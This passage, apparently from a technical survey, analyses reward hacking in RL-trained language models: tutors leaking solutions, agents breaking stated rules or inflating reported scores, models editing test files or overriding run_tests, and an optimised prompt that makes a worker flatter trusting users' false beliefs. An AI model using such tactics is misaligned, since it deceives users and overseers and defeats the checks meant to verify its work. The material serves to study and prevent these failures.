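A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, but only the reward separates good behaviour from bad. Many terminal rewards depend only on the state in which the episode ends, so two episodes that end in the same state earn the same score. Suppose the `median` controller could either have the worker write the patch or have it copy the same patch from a private repository that it has no permission to open. Both episodes score 1, and better tests wouldn't separate them, because the code is correct either way. The reward therefore gives no advantage to writing the patch, and training will favour copying if copying succeeds more often.

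A terminal reward comes at the end of an episode, but it can depend on the whole record of the episode, as some of the rewards below do.

Tutoring is a good test case because how a student reaches the answer matters more than the answer itself. A student who copied the answer and one who worked it out can hand in the same page.

### A tutor rewarded for its student's answers

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, whose method later work calls TutorRL, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to teach mathematics to a frozen student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Working alone, the student could solve each problem in 1% to 60% of attempts. Each dialogue lasted up to 16 turns, and the tutor's prompt included an instruction not to reveal the answer. Afterwards the student attempted the same problem eight times with the whole dialogue in its context. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate,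 $r_{\text{sol}}$.

A third model judged each dialogue twice for leaked answers and twice for teaching style, such as whether the tutor talked too much. The value $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if all four verdicts are favourable and 0 otherwise. Apart from some terms for format and length, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}}),$$

where the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the price of an unfavourable verdict. (In this formula $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty.) The table shows results on 500 held-out problems, with a model from another family as the judge.

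| Training | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda = 1.0$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, training tripled the student's improvement, but the tutor gave the solution away in nine dialogues out of ten. The student did produce the right answer more often, and $r_{\text{sol}}$ correctly measured that and nothing else. The tutor's teaching hardly changed. On MathTutorBench, a separate benchmark, a learned judge rated its guidance above a human teacher's in 39% of cases, compared with 37% before training and 57% for the tutor trained with $\lambda = 1.25$.

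If the judges catch every leak, giving the answer away increases the reward whenever it raises the solve rate by more than $\lambda$. On a problem the student would otherwise fail, the solve rate can rise by close to 1, so with a weight of 0.5, leaking still increases the reward on hard problems. A weight above 1 should make leaking reduce the reward on every problem, yet the tutor trained with 1.25 still leaked in 15.1% of dialogues. The training judge may have missed some leaks, or the run of about 300 updates may have been too short to eliminate leaking.

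Leakage also doesn't fall steadily as $\lambda$ rises. It is 10.6% at $\lambda = 0.75$ and 18.4% at $\lambda = 1.0$. With 500 test dialogues per tutor, sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so separate training runs probably differ by several points. A developer who wants a particular balance would have to train several tutors and compare them.

Even the dialogue that the paper presents as good teaching gives away an answer, and the answer is wrong. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and gets 9, and the student has to find what the squaring key would have shown. The tutor, trained with $\lambda = 0.75$, says the correct answer would have been 81 and then adds, "we're not giving the answer away". But 81 was the number entered, and its square is 6,561. The paper's example of bad teaching on the same problem, in which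 DeepSeek V3 does all the work itself, reaches the correct answer.

### Hiding the tutor's words

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) keeps the same frozen student but changes the test. In its method, EDUARDO, the student takes its final test on a new problem that can be solved the same way. For example, a student tutored on the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 is tested on the sum for 34,034. The software also replaces every tutor message with "(hidden)" during the test, so the student can consult only what it wrote itself.

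Let $p_{\text{pre}}$ be the share of 16 attempts at the new problem that succeed without any tutoring, and $p_{\text{post}}$ the share that succeed after the dialogue. The learning gain is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}} > p_{\text{pre}} \\[2ex] p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A student that improves from 4 correct attempts to 10 has closed half the distance to a perfect score, so its gain is 0.5.

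A judge model then applies two gates, which are conditions that the dialogue must meet to earn its gain. Everything the tutor said must be correct, and the tutor must not have handed over the solution. The full reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \Delta \cdot \gamma_{\text{eff}} & \text{if the dialogue passes both gates and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if it passes both gates and } \Delta \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails either gate,} \end{cases}$$

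where $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$ is a discount between 0 and 1 for tutors that write or reason at length. The whole reward arrives at the end of the dialogue, but it depends on how the tutor behaved as well as on how the student did.

Macina and colleagues trained tutors with 4 billion parameters, leaving out one part at a time to find out what each contributes. The last column shows how often a learned judge chose the tutor's next message over a human teacher's in dialogues from the MathDial dataset.

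| Tutor | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues with handover | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the tutored problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | +0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The tutor trained without gates handed over the solution about twice as often as the one trained with them, and its student did almost as well on the new problem. Macina and colleagues conclude that this student gains about 0.24 whether it constructs the solution or copies it. The learning gain therefore can't replace the gates, even though hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem were meant to make handing over the solution useless.

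The ablation used one model size and one training run per row. The 95% intervals for handover, 27% to 35% with the gates and 57% to 65% without them, account for the random choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. TutorRL's uneven results suggest that this variation can reach several points. The 30-point gap in handover is probably real, but the differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the gain are too small to support any conclusion.

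The 13% in the last row isn't evidence that hiding the tutor's words encourages handover. In that run, 40% of the dialogues broke off early. In 27% of the tutor's turns, its private reasoning used up the length limit, so the student received an empty message, which couldn't give anything away.

Leakage rates from the two papers aren't comparable either. In EDUARDO's environment, TutorRL's 7-billion-parameter tutor leaked the solution in 83% of dialogues, far more than any of the penalised tutors did in the TutorRL paper. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from, leaked in 93% of dialogues in EDUARDO's environment and 29.3% in the TutorRL paper. Because the model is the same, much of the difference between the papers must come from the dialogues and the judging. EDUARDO's training judge counts it as a leak if the tutor names the key method before the student has tried anything,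 even in a question. TutorRL's judge mainly looks for complete answers and for several key steps revealed at once. In EDUARDO's environment, TutorRL's tutor leaked only 10 percentage points less often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which suggests that the penalty mostly taught it to avoid what TutorRL's judge counts as a leak.

### Behaviour that costs nothing

Macina and colleagues explain the persistence of handover with the remark that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". The policy gradient shows why. Treat each dialogue as a choice among several kinds of behaviour, where kind $k$ has the probability $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and earns $R_k$ on average. The expected reward is $J = \sum_k p_k R_k$, and its derivative is

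$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(R_k - J).$$

In TutorRL with $\lambda = 0$, handing over the solution earns more reward than average, so the tutor learns to do it more often. If handing over the solution and drawing out the student's own reasoning earn the same reward, both derivatives are zero and the tutor keeps its initial mix of the two. Chat models start with a strong tendency to give answers. For example, the untrained Qwen3-14B handed over the solution in 98% of EDUARDO's dialogues.

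A gate changes $R_k$. If the judge catches every handover, dialogues with a handover earn −0.2 while others earn around 0.25, so training steadily removes the behaviour. With the gates in place, Qwen3-14B's handover rate fell to 32%. A KL penalty, which Macina and colleagues didn't use, would have kept the tutor closer to its earlier behaviour.

The ablation is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model sent so many empty messages that its 17% handover rate is an unreliable baseline. The 61% rate after training without gates could therefore reflect behavior the model already had or behavior that increased during training. Training Qwen3-14B without gates would have been a clearer test, since its starting rate was known and close to 100%.

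A zero derivative means that, on average, the reward doesn't push the behaviour in either direction. The behaviour can still change, because updates are noisy and the same parameters control many other behaviours. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study this in models that write out their reasoning but earn reward only for the final answer. They measure drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output. They prove that, for any starting model, there are training runs in which the reward never falls and the drift has no upper limit.

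That theorem shows what the reward permits, which may be far from what training does. The experiments are more informative about training. Several runs from the same model on the same data each developed their own peculiar language, as one would expect if the reward wasn't selecting the wording. A prompting policy's prompts could drift in the same way as long as the worker kept responding well to them.

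Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reachable reward, and they take this to suggest that making reasoning readable may reduce performance. The proof is weaker support for that than it seems, because human answers are sometimes wrong, so a model that is always right differs from human language in its answers alone, however readable its reasoning is. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this possibility but still count it as drift. Their example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese, is better evidence. A penalty on mixing made its reasoning more readable but its performance worse, so the unscored mixing may have helped somewhat.

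The same doubt applies to an example in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). During training on creative writing, the share of private reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. The reward model scored only the finished text, but recognising the forum may have helped the model write text that scored well. The paper also describes training for clinical counselling in which unwanted patterns were penalised as they appeared. Rare patterns disappeared within a few updates, while the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training.

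A reward that ignores correctness can also leave it intact. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor to help GPT-4o mini write mathematics solutions that suited different students' preferences. The reward was 1 if a solution matched both of a student's preferences, 0.4 if it matched one and 0 if it matched neither, whether or not the mathematics was right. Even so, GPT-4o mini was about as accurate on a standard set of problems with the trained advisor as without it. Mistakes earned no extra reward, and GPT-4o mini was already good at mathematics.

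Training reduces behaviour that earns even slightly less than the average, as one of EDUARDO's results shows. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help and ask the student to work alone, but after training, the 27-billion-parameter tutor never did this in 100 test situations. Independent work prepares a student for later problems, but each training episode covered only one problem followed by a test. Within that episode, telling the student to work alone takes the place of a question that might have drawn out more usable reasoning. $R_k$ is then below $J$, so the behaviour becomes slightly less likely with every update.

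Moves that did increase the reward within the episode became more common, although they weren't part of its definition. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Affirmations, which had no clear effect on the test, stayed at about 2%.

Longer episodes that cover several problems could reward independent work, but they would take more compute and give a noisier signal. They might also come too late if the tutor no longer makes the moves that encourage such work. Because $p_k$ multiplies the whole derivative, the derivative is zero for a move the tutor never makes, so even a corrected reward would not change that move's probability.

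### Broken rules behind correct results

Customer-service agents often reach the right result in ways their employer forbids. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The benchmark mainly scores the outcome, such as whether the database ends up correct. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation, such as breaking company policy, misstating it to the customer or inventing a detail. When only successes without violations counted, no model succeeded in all four attempts on more than 24% of the tasks.

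GPT-5 judged these violations and was one of the models tested, although Cao and colleagues also analysed 131 cases by hand. Some violations matter far more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 conversations with a perfect score on the related benchmark τ² broke at least one procedural rule. Its most common example is a message that both addresses the customer and calls a tool. The rules forbid this, but it may do no harm.

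Neither paper trained a model. Their figures show how many bad episodes would earn the maximum score if someone used these benchmarks as a terminal reward.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained agents on rewards of this kind. The tasks were simulated workflows with the rules stated in the instructions, and the agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that acted directly instead of prompting a worker. In one workflow, the agent completes computing jobs with the help of an external service and is allowed a limited number of requests. Extra requests get more real work done, so the reward favours breaking the rule even though it measures the work accurately. Training increased both the work done and the number of violations. Even when breaking a rule could raise the reward in only a quarter of the training tasks, the agent did so in 97.9% of attempts at such tasks after 128 updates.

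In another workflow, the agent repairs software and publishes reports on its condition, and the reward depends on the reports. Training raised the reported score nearly to its maximum, while the agent did less actual repair. From the reward alone, a developer couldn't tell this workflow from the first, where higher scores did reflect more work.

Shen's remedy was to subtract a fixed penalty from the terminal reward if the agent had broken a rule at any point in the episode. If $V_s$ is the highest reward available to a rule-breaking agent and $V_c$ the highest available to a compliant one, the best policy is compliant only if

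$$\lambda > V_s - V_c .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, agents trained on the computing jobs also finished 89.1% of tasks without a violation in a type of workflow they hadn't seen, where the rules on evidence changed during the task. Agents trained on the task reward alone did so in 53.1% of tasks, though both groups did all the work. When Shen added the penalty only after an agent had learned to break the rules, it removed only some of the violations. The simulated environments recorded every action, so the penalty used exact checks instead of a judge model, which TutorRL and EDUARDO had to rely on.

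### Penalties, gates and better measurements

A weighted penalty suits behaviour that designers are willing to trade off against the score, such as the number of steps or the cost of a reply. For behaviour they want to eliminate, the weight must satisfy Shen's inequality, so they have to know how much the shortcut can raise the score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, any weight above 1 is large enough in principle. If the score has no upper limit, a higher-scoring shortcut may appear after the designers have chosen the weight.

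TutorRL's paper includes a gated version of the reward in which every rejected dialogue earns $-\lambda$, whatever the student's solve rate, so a high solve rate can't offset a rejection. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the judges reject two dialogues, one with a solve rate of 1 and one with 0.25. Subtracting the penalty from the solve rate gives rewards of 0 and −0.75, so between two tutors that leak, training still favours the one that leaks more effectively. The gated version gives both dialogues −1.

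With $\lambda = 1$, the gate lowered leakage from 18.4% to 5.3%, but it also lowered the rise in the student's solve rate from 24.7 points to 12.6, barely more than the untrained tutor achieved. A penalty of 1.5 gave similar leakage, 5.4%, with a larger rise of 21.2 points. When the tutor could reason privately before each message, the gated version had 6.9% leakage and a rise of 20.5 points. Separate runs seem to vary too much for these results to show whether the gate or the penalty is better.

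With a gate, the tutor also learns nothing from a group in which every dialogue fails. A tutor can pass a gate without teaching well. When TutorRL removed the solve rate from the reward and kept only the judges' approval, leakage fell to 3.4%, but the student improved by only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor.

The score for failing has to be lower than any score a passing episode can get, or the policy may do better by failing. The code-repair reward of Asawa and colleagues meets this condition, because even the slowest success scores higher than a failure. EDUARDO's reward doesn't quite meet it. If a student could solve half the attempts alone but solves none after a confusing dialogue with an honest tutor, that tutor scores −0.5, while a tutor that gives away the solution scores −0.2. This should seldom matter, because the student solved only about 28% of such attempts alone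 and the trained tutors usually helped.

If a policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, designers can remove the forbidden ones. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) does this for a tutoring policy that picks the next topic and earns reward at each step for keeping students engaged. The policy can't pick a topic until the student has mastered its prerequisites. In the paper's tests, this was the only method that consistently reduced reward hacking; changing the reward didn't, and neither did filtering the choices of a policy trained without the restriction. The approach suits a controller that chooses among operations better than a tutor that writes freely, because the tutor has no single action for handing over the solution that designers could remove.

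A better measurement reduces the reward available from the shortcut, so a gate or penalty has less to offset. In EDUARDO's ablation, the tutor tested on the problem it had just taught compared worst with human teachers. Macina and colleagues argue that their gates need no tuning because nothing else in the reward conflicts with them, and the same settings worked for models from 4 to 27 billion parameters. TutorRL's experiments used only one size of tutor, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have needed a different weight for each size.

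*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) also changed what it measured, rewarding a teacher model when its explanation raises the probability a student model assigns to the correct solution. Some text raises that probability without giving the student any reasoning to follow, so a second reward term measures whether the explanation makes sense to a student that has seen only the question.

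While developing EDUARDO, Macina and colleagues saw tutors exploit the new measurement in two ways. Some stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so that it appeared in the text still visible during the test. Others sent empty pleasantries and received credit for the gain from the student's unaided work. The judge is now instructed to reject both.

They also designed the length discount to resist padding. A message within the 150-token budget gets a factor of 1, and a longer message of $t$ tokens gets $1/(1 + ((t - 150)/150)^2)$, so a 450-token lecture gets 0.2. The discount is the average of these factors, weighted by message length. If a tutor surrounds the lecture with nine five-token remarks, the weighted average is 0.27, while a plain average would be 0.92.

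The measurement also depends on the quality of the simulated student. Every competent tutor in EDUARDO's environment produced a gain between 0.19 and 0.29, and two that gave away the solution in most dialogues still produced 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues therefore base their claims about teaching quality on outside benchmarks, which use their own simulated students and model judges. Human learners remember, forget and lose patience in ways that a frozen model doesn't.

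*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) classified 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that only ten measured human learning directly, just one of which tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. The survey describes one trial whose outcome a tutor couldn't raise by giving answers away. Over five months in a high school, a system trained by reinforcement learning chose practice problems for some students while others followed a fixed sequence. The students with the adaptive sequence did better on a final exam taken without help.

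## Terminal scorers that make mistakes

The tutoring rewards counted correct answers accurately but left out other things that mattered. Other rewards target the right outcome, such as working code, but depend on a scorer that sometimes misjudges it. A test suite can pass a broken program, and a judge can accept a wrong answer that sounds confident. These errors are false positives, failures that earn the reward for success. False negatives are successes that the scorer rejects, such as the correct PlanBench plans that failed scoring because of the reasoning written above them.

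### How a rare false positive grows

Suppose a prompter writes two kinds of prompt for a set of hard bugs. With an honest prompt, the worker fixes the bug and passes the tests 30% of the time. The other kind tells the worker to recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs, so the worker always passes the tests without fixing the bug. Before training, 1% of the prompts are of this second kind.

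The exploiting prompts earn 1 and the honest ones 0.3 on average, so training makes the exploit more common from the first update. But the policy gradient scales each change by how common the behaviour already is, so the exploit spreads slowly at first. With exact gradients and a constant step size, it takes about seven times as many updates to go from 1% to 10% of prompts as from 10% to 50%. A developer who inspects a few dozen early episodes will probably see nothing wrong. By the end of training, the average score has risen from 0.31 to 1 and the share of bugs fixed has fallen from 30% to zero.

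Training reinforces exploits faster on hard tasks. If the worker never actually fixes a certain bug, the first episode that exploits the scorer is the only success in its group of eight, so it gets the largest advantage GRPO can give to one episode. If the worker fixes the bug every time, all eight episodes score 1 and an exploit among them gets zero advantage.

Training therefore favours the exploit only if the honest alternative sometimes fails. When two behaviours on the same task always earn the same score, the KL-penalised optimum leaves their relative odds where they started. *Wrong the Same Way* uses this as its baseline and adds that a plain policy gradient shifts the odds towards whichever behaviour is already more common. Under a plain policy gradient, a rare exploit should then become less likely relative to a common correct answer, at least if the policy learns about each task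 separately.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

A scorer that errs at random does much less damage. Let $q$ be the probability that a prompt leads to a real success, $f$ the chance that the scorer passes a failure and $n$ the chance that it fails a success. The prompt's expected score is

$$q(1-n) + (1-q)f = f + (1-n-f)\,q .$$

As long as $f + n$ is below 1, a better prompt still has a higher expected score. With both error rates at 10%, a prompt that never works averages 0.1 and one that works 60% of the time averages 0.58. The errors shrink the differences between prompts' expected scores, so training is slower but still moves toward better prompts.

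This holds only if $f$ is the same for every prompt. A prompt that triggers a blind spot in the scorer has an $f$ close to 1, so it nearly always scores 1 even though its $q$ is zero. The policy can repeat that behaviour and be rewarded almost every time, whereas a random error in its favour seldom recurs.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the effect of random errors by training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up, the software had probability $p$ of inverting every test result for the whole group of attempts. Inverting the scores reverses every advantage, so the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. At $p = 0.2$, the average advantage still has the correct sign and 60% of its correct size.

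On 90 other problems, checked without errors, the model scored 0.890 after training with an error-free scorer. Error rates of 5% to 20% during training lowered the score by less than one point and a rate of 30% lowered it by two, but a rate of 40% lowered it substantially. The intervals are wide, and at a 20% error rate the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Scoring errors in single attempts did more harm than errors across whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864 when the software inverted results one attempt at a time and 0.891 when it inverted whole groups. An error in scoring a single attempt can make the worst attempt in a group look like the best. But most of these comparisons rest on one or two training runs.

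Replacing the tests with a model that read the code and predicted the results lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. A judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar code, which would explain part of the loss, but the smaller judge may also have made more mistakes. Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors don't model persistent blind spots, so the paper's title is better supported as a claim about noise than about imperfect scorers in general.

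### One error on many tasks

Exploits also differ in how many tasks they work on. *Wrong the Same Way*, a study from November 2026, varied this number in an experiment small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. A network with 101,706 parameters answered 64 multiplication questions, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, giving a two-digit answer to each. The scorer accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each question. In one condition every question had its own wrong answer, in another all 64 shared the same one, and the other conditions fell in between. The scorer's false positive rate was the same in every condition.

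The network began with 44% accuracy, and on average 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong. After training, accuracy was 97.4% and 2.5% of accepted answers were wrong when each question had its own wrong answer. When all the questions shared one wrong answer, accuracy was 84.0% and 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong.

Results for a shared wrong answer ranged from 2% to 56% across runs, and half the runs ended at about 11% or below. Results were clearer with other training settings. With a learning rate three times as high, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by 60 points on average. With GRPO, it rose by 66 points when the wrong answer was shared and fell by 10 points when the wrong answers were separate.

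The cause is that all the questions train the same weights. Suppose that a fraction $u$ of the questions accept the answer 55, and that the scorer accepts a fraction $V$ of the network's answers to each question. Where 55 is accepted it has an advantage of $1-V$, and where it is rejected it has an advantage of $-V$. If the network gives 55 equally often everywhere and each question influences the others equally, the total push on 55 is proportional to

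$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V .$$

With $u = 0.25$, training makes 55 more likely when the pass rate is 10% and less likely once it reaches 50%. This reversal never happens with an exploit that works on every task. When each question had its own copy of the network, the number of questions sharing an answer made little difference, as this account predicts. The formula covers only one of the ways questions affect one another, and the paper finds that the other effects are about as large.

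The number of errors a scorer makes is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. The study compared two repairs that each removed 64 wrong question–answer pairs from the accepted list. One removed the wrong answer that all questions shared, and the other removed a different wrong answer from each question. Accuracy was 8 points higher after the first repair than after the second, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate. The training score was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reveal the difference.

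Gaps in test suites usually differ from task to task, whereas overwriting the test file works on all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* suggests that this difference could explain why some earlier studies found that training amplifies exploits while others found that models only kept the ones they had. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the relevant quantities in those studies.

### A test file the model can edit

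*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied an exploit that works on every puzzle. The model gets some numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its expression into one Python file, and a second file tests it. The model can edit both, so it can pass by changing the target or by making the test always return "True". The training reward was 1 if the test file passed, plus a small term for format. The researchers used the true reward, whether the expression solved the original puzzle, only to evaluate the models.

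Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open-weight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. Developers often first train a model to imitate a stronger one, so they also collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and 1.2% of the kept solutions were cheats. The filter relied on the same faulty scorer, so it removed honest failures but kept cheats that passed.

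After imitating these solutions, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then brought out cheating in some of them within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating in over 96% of final evaluations. Llama 3.1 8B, trained in the same way, stayed near zero. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, but one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, reached about 80% when cheats made up 5% of a set of 2,000 examples. That set contained fewer cheats than the original (about 100 rather than about 190), so the proportion of cheats seems to matter more than the number.

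Training also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

The habit spread to ordinary programming problems in HumanEval, a Python benchmark, where the models were shown up to three tests and the rest were hidden. Of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solutions that passed the visible tests, 4% cheated before any training and 41% did afterwards, for example by copying expected values into the code. A small language model classified the solutions, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

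### What carries over to a prompter

These three studies trained the model that answers. A prompter's worker is frozen, so training can't make it more inclined to cheat. Exploits can still grow in the same way, because their growth depends only on how often the policy produces a behaviour and how much reward that behaviour earns. But the exploits available to a prompter depend on what the worker will do. A prompter earns nothing by asking for an edited test file if the worker refuses, while a compliant worker might edit the file on the first attempt if the request is worded the right way.

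Sharing probably matters more for a prompter. The RLPE prompter writes one prompt for a whole benchmark, so a trick that works on every question can raise the average score far more than one that works on a single question in 64. The single-question trick can add at most 1.6 points, and its extra instruction may distract the worker on the other 63 questions. An advisor that writes separate guidance for each input can use a trick only on the inputs where it raises the score, although its weights still link those inputs, as the tiny network's weights did.

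The Countdown-Code results also suggest caution about a prompter's first training data. If developers start by training it to imitate high-scoring prompts, some of those prompts will exploit the scorer unless developers select them with a more reliable one. The rates in these studies shouldn't be generalized, because the multiplication study used planted errors and two-digit answers, and the rates in Countdown-Code ranged from near zero to 96% even among similar models.

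### Exploits in plain English

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll came closer to the case of a prompter by optimising a prompt against three deliberately faulty scorers. They used GEPA, which searches over the text of a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. GEPA runs the worker on many examples with the current prompt and scores the replies. It then shows the examples, replies and scores to a second language model, which proposes a better prompt. GEPA keeps the best prompts for the next round.

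In the first environment, Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The scorer rewarded the hinted answer when there was a hint and the correct answer otherwise.

The second, Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users with implausible beliefs, and the worker could see notes from their past conversations. The scorer rewarded agreement with users who had followed AI advice without question, and disagreement with sceptical users. This imitates training on user approval, so it also measures the wrong outcome.

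In the third, Word Chain, the worker linked words through common phrases, as in "rock", "roll", "dice", and then criticised its own chain. The judge read both and was more likely to reject a link if the criticism mentioned a weakness.

Most of the GEPA prompts that caused a lot of hacking described the exploit openly. One prompt for the Targeted Sycophancy environment instructed the worker to scan the user's history for signs of "blind trust". If the worker found them, it should confirm the user's suspicion and mention things like security reports and quantum technology. If the user checked facts or consulted professionals, it should attribute the same suspicion to stress or a cognitive error. Models that Biddulph and Carroll trained by reinforcement learning hacked at similar rates, but their written reasoning mentioned the strategy less consistently. In Targeted Sycophancy, it very rarely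 mentioned treating trusting users differently.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the instructions that described hacking. The training score generally fell, the hacking rate fell, and the true reward rose because the remaining text included useful advice. For Targeted Sycophancy, one edited prompt kept the advice to explain the lack of scientific evidence and recommend therapy, but no longer included the instruction to sort users by how trusting they were.

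Deletion sometimes left a less obvious cause of hacking in the prompt. The line "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the worker copy hinted answers more often when the hint looked like a grading script. A list of suggested jargon, including "Quantum" and "Surveillance", led the worker to support false beliefs. The worker still hacked less often than with the full prompt.

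A prompt can also omit an exploit that the worker uses without being told to. In an early version of Word Chain, the worker often skipped the self-criticism from the start, so GEPA's prompts did not need to mention it. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the task instructions before they could use the environment to study learned hacking.

### How far the readability extends

GEPA changes no weights. It stores what it learns in the final prompt, which a person can read and edit before anyone uses it. With reinforcement learning, what the prompter learns is in its weights, and each prompt it writes shows only how it handles one input.

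A prompter like RLPE's keeps much of the advantage, because developers can read its single prompt, delete suspicious lines and use the edited version. An advisor, however, might exploit the scorer only on rare inputs that nobody has read. Deleting a bad sentence from one piece of advice does not change the advisor's weights, so similar advice will appear again. A controller that chooses operations produces only a sequence such as `draft`, `test`, `submit`, with no explanation.

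The prompts' style may also change. GEPA's optimiser is an ordinary language model not trained to write these prompts, so it writes plain English. A trained prompter's wording can drift away from it, because a terminal score rewards only the text's effect. Biddulph and Carroll make a similar exception for optimisers trained to write illegible prompts.

Readability may also reduce performance. In two of the three environments, none of GEPA's prompts scored as high as reinforcement learning. Showing the optimiser examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. Some of the gap may come from strategies that are hard to put into words, which would also be the hardest to find in a trained prompter.

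Prompt search can distort a task even when the scorer applies its rules correctly. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) examined prompts optimised for 148 writing instructions that a program can check. One optimiser, TextGrad, changed "at least 50 sentences" to "exactly 65" and sometimes banned words that the original instruction allowed. A judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts as gaming the criteria, compared with 37% of those from the paper's own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original instructions, so the absolute rates are probably too high. A reply with 65 sentences still meets the original requirement, but the harm is that the optimised prompt adds constraints the user never asked for.

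### Penalising and screening detected hacks

If developers can detect an exploit, they can lower its reward. Khalifa and colleagues tried this on the model that had cheated most. In separate runs, a solution that passed by tampering earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, with larger penalties reducing it more, and the true reward kept improving. Cheating on HumanEval also fell, from 38% to 15%. Even under the largest penalty, tampering earned more than an honest failure, so it still raised the expected reward on puzzles the model could rarely solve.

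Cleaning the data was the least demanding remedy. When Khalifa and colleagues removed cheating solutions before the imitation stage, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. Cleaning required checking the true result of each solution once, while the penalty required a check for edited files during training. Instructions not to tamper also reduced cheating, but the true reward settled near 40% with a mild version and fell to zero with a strict one.

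A benchmark from December 2025 compared penalties with screening, which leaves detected hacks out of the update. In it, Qwen3-4B trained on programming problems with a scorer that called a function named `run_tests`. Any function of that name in the model's code replaced the real one. With neither remedy, the trained model hacked about 79% of the time. With a perfect detector, penalties cut this to about zero and screening cut it to 0.9%, and the resulting models programmed at least as well as one trained without the loophole.

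Screening was weaker because the model often wrote a fake `run_tests` next to a correct solution. Those episodes kept their reward, so the model continued to replace the tests more and more often. With less accurate detectors, penalties still prevented hacking more reliably than screening, but they reduced programming skill more because they also lowered the reward for legitimate solutions.

The size of the penalty has to allow for missed hacks. In one of the benchmark's runs, an honest failure earned 0.5 for its format, a caught hack also earned 0.5 and a missed hack earned 3.5. The detector caught 90% of hacks, so a hack earned $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$ on average. That is more than an honest failure, and hacking took over. Subtracting a further $c$ from each caught hack makes hacking worse than failing when

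$$0.9\,(0.5 - c) + 0.1 \times 3.5 < 0.5 ,$$

which requires $c$ to be more than one third. If the policy learned to escape detection half the time, $c$ would have to be more than 3.

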